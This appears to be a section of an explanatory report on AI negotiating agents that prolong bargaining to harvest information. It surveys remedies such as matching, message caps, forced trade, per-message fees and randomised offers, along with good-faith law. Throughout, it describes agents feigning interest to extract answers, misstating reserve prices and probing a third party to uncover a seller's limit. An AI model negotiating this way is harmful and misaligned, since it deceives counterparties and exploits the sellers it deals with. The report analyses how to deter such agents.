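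Several signs of stalling would have to be read differently when the negotiator is a program. A slow reply may only mean that its servers are busy. A claim to lack authority is also weaker evidence, since many agents do need their owner's approval. Glozman and colleagues suggest asking suspected false negotiators pointed questions to increase their discomfort, but this may have no effect on a program. Promising cooperation while avoiding the actual terms should remain a useful warning sign, because it doesn't depend on speed or feelings.

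Complete chat records let Glozman and colleagues measure patterns that the participants had missed. A seller's software could keep such records for every customer and detect a buyer that has asked detailed questions in 300 negotiations without ever buying. The buyer's software could also save all the answers for later deals, so each answer may be worth more to it than to a person who would forget most of them.

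## Protocols and rules that limit negotiating for information

If a seller's records show that a buyer negotiates for information without buying, the seller can refuse to talk to it. A marketplace can also set rules under which this isn't worthwhile for the buyer. Buron and colleagues proposed three such rules in the paper that defined the message-counting agent.

### Matching, a cap and a forced trade

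The rules cover the start, the course and the end of the talks:

- Matching: before the talks, a trusted third party collects both reserve prices and lets the two sides negotiate only if some price would suit both.
- A cap: the talks fail if the two sides haven't agreed after a fixed number of messages. A known last message would favour whoever sends it, so the third party waits for both sides' offers and passes them on simultaneously.
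- Forced trade: if one side rejects the deal or the talks reach the cap, the two sides trade anyway. The buyer pays the reserve price it declared, the seller receives the one it declared, and the community keeps the difference.

In the running example, if talks failed, the buyer would pay 20, the seller would receive 10, and the community would confiscate the other 10. Neither side would gain anything. If the marketplace kept that 10, it would profit from failed talks, so somebody else should receive it.

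Forced trade mainly deters agents that only pretend to want the good. An agent might have no use for the good but gain 5 from the talks. Under ordinary rules, it can talk, walk away and keep the 5. Under all three rules, it has to declare at least 10 to meet the seller, and then has to buy at 10 or more. It would make a net loss of at least 5, so it stays away. The deterrent is weaker if the agent can resell the good. If somebody else would pay 9 for it, the agent may lose as little as 1 on the trade.

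A buyer that wants the good and declares its reserve price honestly risks much less. If it values the good at 20, paying 20 leaves it as well off as walking away. A message-counting buyer can therefore still talk until the cap and keep the value of every message.

### Two theorems and an open gap

Buron and colleagues prove two results about these rules. The first concerns a buyer that learns more as the number of messages grows. Under all three rules, it has no reason to declare more than its zero-utility price at the cap, which is the price at which a deal after the last permitted message would be worth nothing to it. The proof considers what could happen if it declared more:

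- The talks fail. The buyer pays the price it declared and ends up with negative utility.
- The buyer accepts a price above its zero-utility price to avoid paying the even higher one it declared. Its utility is still negative.
- The buyer gets a price below its zero-utility price. An honest seller's reserve price must then be lower still, so the third party would have matched the two without the exaggeration.

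This limit is loose. In the formula from the third section, with a base of 10 and room for 90 proposals, a buyer who values the good at 20 has a zero-utility price of 40 at the cap. Suppose it declares 30 and meets a seller whose reserve price is 25. If it had honestly declared 20, the two would not have been matched and the buyer would have gained nothing. By declaring 30, it can negotiate until the cap and get a utility of 10 even if it then has to pay 30. Matching is meant to prevent talks between such incompatible parties, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

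The other theorem states that both sides prefer any agreement between their declared reserve prices to a failure. If the talks fail, the buyer pays the price it declared. An agreement lets it pay less, and every agent in the model prefers a better price when the messages are the same. The same argument applies to the seller. But the comparison holds the messages fixed, so it gives neither side a reason to agree early. By the formula, the message-counting buyer gets a utility of 6.83 from paying 14 after one proposal and 26 from paying the same price after 90 proposals.

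Buron and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a buyer from declaring less than it would pay. If the buyer declares 12, the third party lets it talk only to sellers with reserve prices of 12 or less. If the talks fail, the buyer still buys at 12 and gains 8. The buyer negotiates less often this way, but it makes a profit whenever it does.

The buyer also learns from the third party's approval that the seller would accept 12. If buyers may declare again after a refusal, a buyer could start at 5 and raise its declaration by 0.10 at a time until the third party approved at 10. It would then know the seller's reserve price almost exactly, and would get the good for 10 even if the talks failed. Allowing each buyer only one declaration per seller would prevent this search, provided that the buyer can't return under another name.

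When buyers understate their reserve prices and sellers overstate theirs, they can miss trades that would benefit both. A buyer that declares 14 and a seller that declares 16 will not trade, although a trade would create a surplus of 10. Buron and colleagues expect competition among several negotiators to help, presumably because a buyer that understates its reserve price may lose the good to a rival. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, described in the first section, implies that no rule for voluntary trade can prevent all of these losses without an outside subsidy.

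### What happened to each type of agent

The researchers tested matching alone, a 500-message cap alone, and all three rules together. Ideally, the rules would lower the welfare of message-counting agents, raise that of secretive agents, and leave price-only agents unaffected.

| Change in average welfare | Price-only | Message-counting | Secretive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Doubled | Fell by a sixth | Went from negative to positive, at nearly the same size |
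| Cap of 500 messages | Fell by 10% | Fell by 10% against price-only agents, rose by about 10% against secretive ones | Stayed negative, but the loss shrank by 9% |
| All three rules | Quadrupled | Fell by a sixth | Became positive, at about three times the size of the original loss |

Matching helps less than the doubled average suggests. A price-only pair with incompatible reserve prices gets zero whether or not it negotiates, so matching can raise the average only by excluding such pairs. If buyers' and sellers' reserve prices came from the same normal distribution, half of all pairs would be incompatible, and excluding them would by itself double the average. Real agents would still benefit, because they could use the time saved to negotiate with a more suitable partner.

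Buron and colleagues attribute the quadrupling to agents conceding faster in order to agree before the cap. But the simulated agents follow preset curves, so they presumably concede faster because of how the researchers set the curves, not because they are responding to the threat of a forced trade. The researchers also note that the rules work only if agents declare their true intentions.

A cap on the length of negotiations can by itself give message-counting agents free information. The longest negotiations then end without a deal, and these agents keep what they have learned and buy nothing. Secretive opponents demand better terms as talks go on, so the cap also protects message-counting agents from bad late deals. This protection depends on the model's faulty rule for when agents leave, since a rational buyer would refuse an overpriced deal without any cap.

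A tighter cap would limit what an agent can learn, but it would also restrict useful talk. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading games, for instance, the GPT-5.1 agents gained much more with twelve messages than with two when each knew only its own values.

### A fee for each message

A per-round fee makes continuing less attractive. According to the fourth section, the two sides agree at once if the buyer's gain from a round of talk, g, is at most (1 − δ)S, which is 1 when S = 10 and δ = 0.9. A buyer with a g of 1.20 is over this threshold, but a fee of 0.20 lowers its net gain to 1 and makes immediate agreement possible again. The seller hardly benefits, because at the threshold the buyer still gets the whole surplus and pays 10. It would take a fee of 1.20 to bring the price back to 14.74.

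It matters who pays the fee and who receives it. For a buyer that gains 0.50 from each round and makes the first offer, the formula from the fourth section gives these prices:

| Fee for each round without a deal | Price |
|---|---|
| None | 12.37 |
| Buyer pays 0.20 to the marketplace | 13.32 |
| Both sides pay 0.20 to the marketplace | 12.26 |
| Buyer pays 0.20 to the seller | 14.37 |

In all four cases the two sides agree in the first round, so the fee affects the price only as a threat. Charging both sides leaves the seller slightly worse off than charging no fee, because the seller then has more to lose from delay. But a marketplace may have to charge both sides if it can't tell which one seeks information.

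Paying the fee to the seller raises the price the most but doesn't shorten talks that would otherwise be endless. If g is 1.20, a payment of 0.50 per round would leave the buyer with 0.70 and give the seller 0.50. Together they would still gain 1.20 from each round, more than the 1 they lose by waiting, so they would keep talking.

Fees are harder to set for fast programs. With δ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.01, so the fee for a buyer with a g of 1.20 must be at least 1.19. The marketplace would have to know almost exactly what the information is worth to the buyer.

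High fees also burden agents that care only about the price. In Buron and colleagues' formula, the fee must reach 0.83 to remove any gain from the first message. The price-only buyer in the third section, which didn't know how low the seller would go, planned nine offers at a fee of 0.20. At 0.83 it would plan three, and the chance that the seller refuses every offer would rise from 6% to 22%.

### The right to leave

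The seller's right to leave does not depend on a marketplace. In the fourth section, a standing offer of 10.01 from someone else made a buyer with a g of 1.20 settle at once. But the seller must have an alternative and recognise when to use it. In Glozman and colleagues' experiment, most people who faced a false negotiator never broke off the talks.

Forced trade can take this protection away. Suppose the seller declares a reserve price of 10, and a third party offers it 14 during the talks. Ordinarily the seller could accept that offer, but under forced trade it is committed to the original buyer and may receive only 10. Sellers who expect better offers would therefore have reason to declare higher reserve prices or avoid the marketplace.

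Agents can also help each other see when to leave. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) proposes a protocol in which an agent may attach a constraint to a counter-offer, such as ruling out one option. The other agent can then look for a deal that meets the constraint or conclude that none exists. A cautious agent can hold back each constraint until it becomes relevant, so it may reach a deal without revealing them all. In talks about a single price, though, the constraint is a claimed reserve price, and a seller whose true reserve price is 10 can claim that it is 15.

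### Giving or selling the information at the start

If a buyer prolongs the talks to get answers, the seller could provide them all at once. For one buyer in the fourth section, the gain from talk starts at 3 and shrinks each round. If talk could continue forever, these gains would add up to 10 before discounting. The best outcome the two sides could reach by talking gave the buyer 10.78 and the seller 2.61.

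If the seller can instead hand over all the answers in the first round, the information is worth 10 to the buyer and an immediate trade is worth another 10 to the pair. If the seller charges 4 for the information and they trade at 14.74, the buyer gains 11.26 and the seller gains 8.74, so both do better than they would by prolonging the talks.

Several things can prevent such a sale. A buyer can't judge information before seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterwards. The buyer also needs proof that the seller's answers are true. If the answers include the seller's reserve price, the buyer may use it to bargain harder, so the seller does best to offer facts that are useful mainly in other deals. If the buyer is an agent that measures information by counting messages, no disclosure would satisfy it.

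### Randomised offers

A negotiator can also make its own offers less informative. Rani tested this defence against the programs that had inferred private limits from concession curves. The defended agent adds random noise to each offer, with the most noise in the early rounds and less toward the end, when a strange offer could spoil a deal. It then caps each offer at its budget.

| | Fixed curve | Randomised offers |
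|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 5% of the range of limits | 81.7–83.3% | 32.5–40.2% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the private limit | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The talks also took 1.43 times as long, so an opponent that counts messages might benefit from the defence. The failure rate rose from 3.0% to 9.6%. The higher final price is a loss for a buyer, who would pay 18.16 instead of 17.80 with a limit of 20, though Rani treats it as a small improvement. Quadrupling the noise reduced the accuracy of the estimates to 26.5% but raised the price to 95.4% of the limit.

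The programs in the table had learned from undefended negotiations. Rani also tested a neural network that adapted to the randomised offers, but its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.1%. These estimates are still much better than guessing the middle of the range. The negotiations in the test lasted at most three rounds, and the programs again only watched them.

Rani's mathematical guarantee adds little protection. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much more likely any sequence of offers can be under one budget than under a similar one. By Rani's formula, the last round alone allows this ratio to reach e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The proof also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public limit, but the tested agent capped them at its private budget. An opponent that sees offers repeatedly stop at $3,000 can guess that $3,000 is the budget.

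Repeated talks weaken the defence further, so it is weakest against opponents that collect information for later deals. In the main test, with the range of limits scaled to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.25. If a buyer's limit stays the same and the noise is independent each time, averaging over 25 negotiations reduces even the highest noise level to 0.05, the margin of error that Rani counted as accurate.

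### An intermediary after the deal

Some private facts would help both sides if they could share them safely. A buyer with a product launch next week wants a quick sale, and the seller may want one too. But the buyer hides its deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they agree on a price, the buyer can reveal the deadline without that risk.

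Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an intermediary that uses this change in incentives. An information fiduciary is a third party that receives confidential facts from both sides and may not use them against the side that disclosed them. In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for three minutes and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. The control group kept its original deals.

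Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and fell in the other two. The improvements came from other terms, such as the timing of payment and who would handle the transfer. All the proposals contained such terms, compared with 16% of the same pairs' original agreements. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 in the treatment group and 4.90 in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.38 to 1.11).

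Earlier software for improving finished deals had less success. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, which Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs reached inefficient deals, but only 52 entered the stage for improving them and 21 succeeded. Those systems relied on preferences people had stated before the talks, and the pairs had to negotiate again to change anything. By contrast, once people had reached a deal, the language model asked them what they wanted and wrote the proposal itself.

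The higher satisfaction may not come entirely from better terms. The control group had no interview, and the instructions told the treatment group that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". The study measured what people thought of their agreements, not what those agreements later earned them, and it did not include anyone who negotiated to gather information.

For an agent that values information, the timing of disclosure may matter more than the intermediary. Yang and Nyarko describe an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could lower the price, but 94% of winners recommended it afterwards. If people reveal the most useful facts only after a deal, an agent that wants those facts has a reason to reach a deal first.

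An information fiduciary doesn't tell either party most of what it hears from the other, but its proposals can still give hints. For example, a new clause requiring payment within two days suggests that one party is in a hurry. The operator also has to be trustworthy, because a company that stored the interviews and sold what it learned would itself profit from other people's negotiations. Yang and Nyarko's intermediary served one transaction and did not sell its information.

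### Whom the parties have to trust

Most of these remedies need either a third party that both sides trust or honest statements from the negotiators:

| Remedy | Trusted third party | Honest declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Needed to compare reserve prices | Needed from both sides |
| Cap on messages | Needed only for simultaneous offers | Not needed |
| Forced trade | Needed to enforce the trade | Needed; the rule discourages only some exaggeration |
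| Fee per message | Needed to collect the fee, unless one side pays the other | Not needed, but the fee has to suit the agent's motive |
| Right to leave | Not needed | Not needed |
| Disclosure or sale at the start | Needed if the seller can't prove its answers | Needed unless there is proof |
| Randomised offers | Not needed | Not needed |
| Information fiduciary | Needed to keep secrets | Needed in the interviews |

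### The duty to negotiate in good faith

Dishonest negotiators may also face legal liability. The Principles of International Commercial Contracts (UNIDROIT, 2016), from an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law, apply mainly when the parties choose them. Under Article 2.1.15, parties are free to negotiate and aren't liable merely for failing to agree, but a party that negotiates in bad faith must compensate the other for its losses. The article's main example of bad faith is entering or continuing talks "when intending not to reach an agreement".

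The official comments in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2* give the example of a buyer who negotiates for a restaurant only to keep a competitor from getting it. When the competitor buys another restaurant, the buyer breaks off the talks, and the owner has to sell for less. The buyer owes the owner the difference in price.

The duty to negotiate in good faith can also apply to negotiating for information. Quagliato (2008), in *The duty to negotiate in good faith*, lists holding talks to discover business secrets, with no intention of agreeing, as a ground for liability. Febbrajo (2016) describes a similar duty in Article 1337 of the Italian Civil Code, which protects people from futile talks with someone who does not genuinely intend to conclude a contract.

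Compensation for losses may be too small to deter anyone. The message-counting buyer in the third section collected information worth 12.67 from 33 messages. If each reply cost the seller 0.01 and the seller missed no other sale, its loss would be 0.33. UNIDROIT's rule on confidentiality, Article 2.1.16, suits this case better because compensation may depend on what the other party gained. But the rule covers only confidential information. A buyer may normally use anything else it hears, such as quoting one supplier's offer to get better terms from another.

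The rule in Article 2.1.15 also does not restrict most of the agents considered so far. A buyer that gains 0.50 from each round and would still buy at 12.37 intends to reach an agreement, however much it values the talks. An agent clearly breaks the rule only if it would refuse every price the seller could accept.

Even then, the seller has to prove intent. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a database of decisions on the Principles, contains 1,609 cases. Ten concern Article 2.1.15, and two of these involve talks held with no intention of agreeing. The small number doesn't show that such talks are rare, since victims may not notice them or may find a lawsuit too expensive.

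The problem is more familiar in American labour law because employers and unions have a statutory duty to bargain in good faith, though neither has to make a concession. In the First Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Reed & Prince Mfg. Co* (1953), an employer had attended a long series of meetings that produced no agreement. The court had to infer from all of the employer's conduct whether the meetings were an "elaborate pretense" or an honest failure to agree. In *Garden Ridge Management, Inc* (2006), the NLRB still described inferring a party's intent from its conduct as "often difficult".

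English law has been more sceptical of a duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords called such a duty "unworkable in practice" and asked how a court could police it. The Lords reasoned that negotiators may pursue their own interests, including by threatening to withdraw in the hope of a better offer.

A rule can test for something easier to observe than intent. Farnsworth (1987), in *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements*, quotes a test by the legal scholar Charles Knapp, under which a party negotiates in bad faith if it both insists on terms it can't reasonably have expected the other side to accept and demonstrably gains by avoiding the deal. Trans-Lex's *Principle of pre-contractual liability* adopts nearly the same test. The test might identify a buyer that opens at 8, raises its offer by one cent at a time and sells the seller's answers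 to a competitor. Low offers alone would prove little, since a buyer that cares only about price and concedes late makes them too.

Parties can also agree in advance to negotiate in good faith, which makes stronger remedies available. *Agreements to negotiate in good faith* (Cohen, 2016), a draft comment on Article 2.1.15, suggests that they define this duty further by setting a timetable or standards of confidentiality. A breach of the timetable would be much easier to prove than a lack of intent to reach an agreement. Courts could also order the parties to negotiate, but that would hardly punish an agent that values the information it gets from talks.

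Software may sometimes make intent easier to prove. If an owner instructs an agent to collect information and never buy, the instruction is direct evidence, provided the seller can obtain it. But an owner who sincerely wants a deal may use an agent that learned in training to prefer long exchanges. A rule about the owner's intent would probably not cover that agent, even if the agent harmed the seller just as much.
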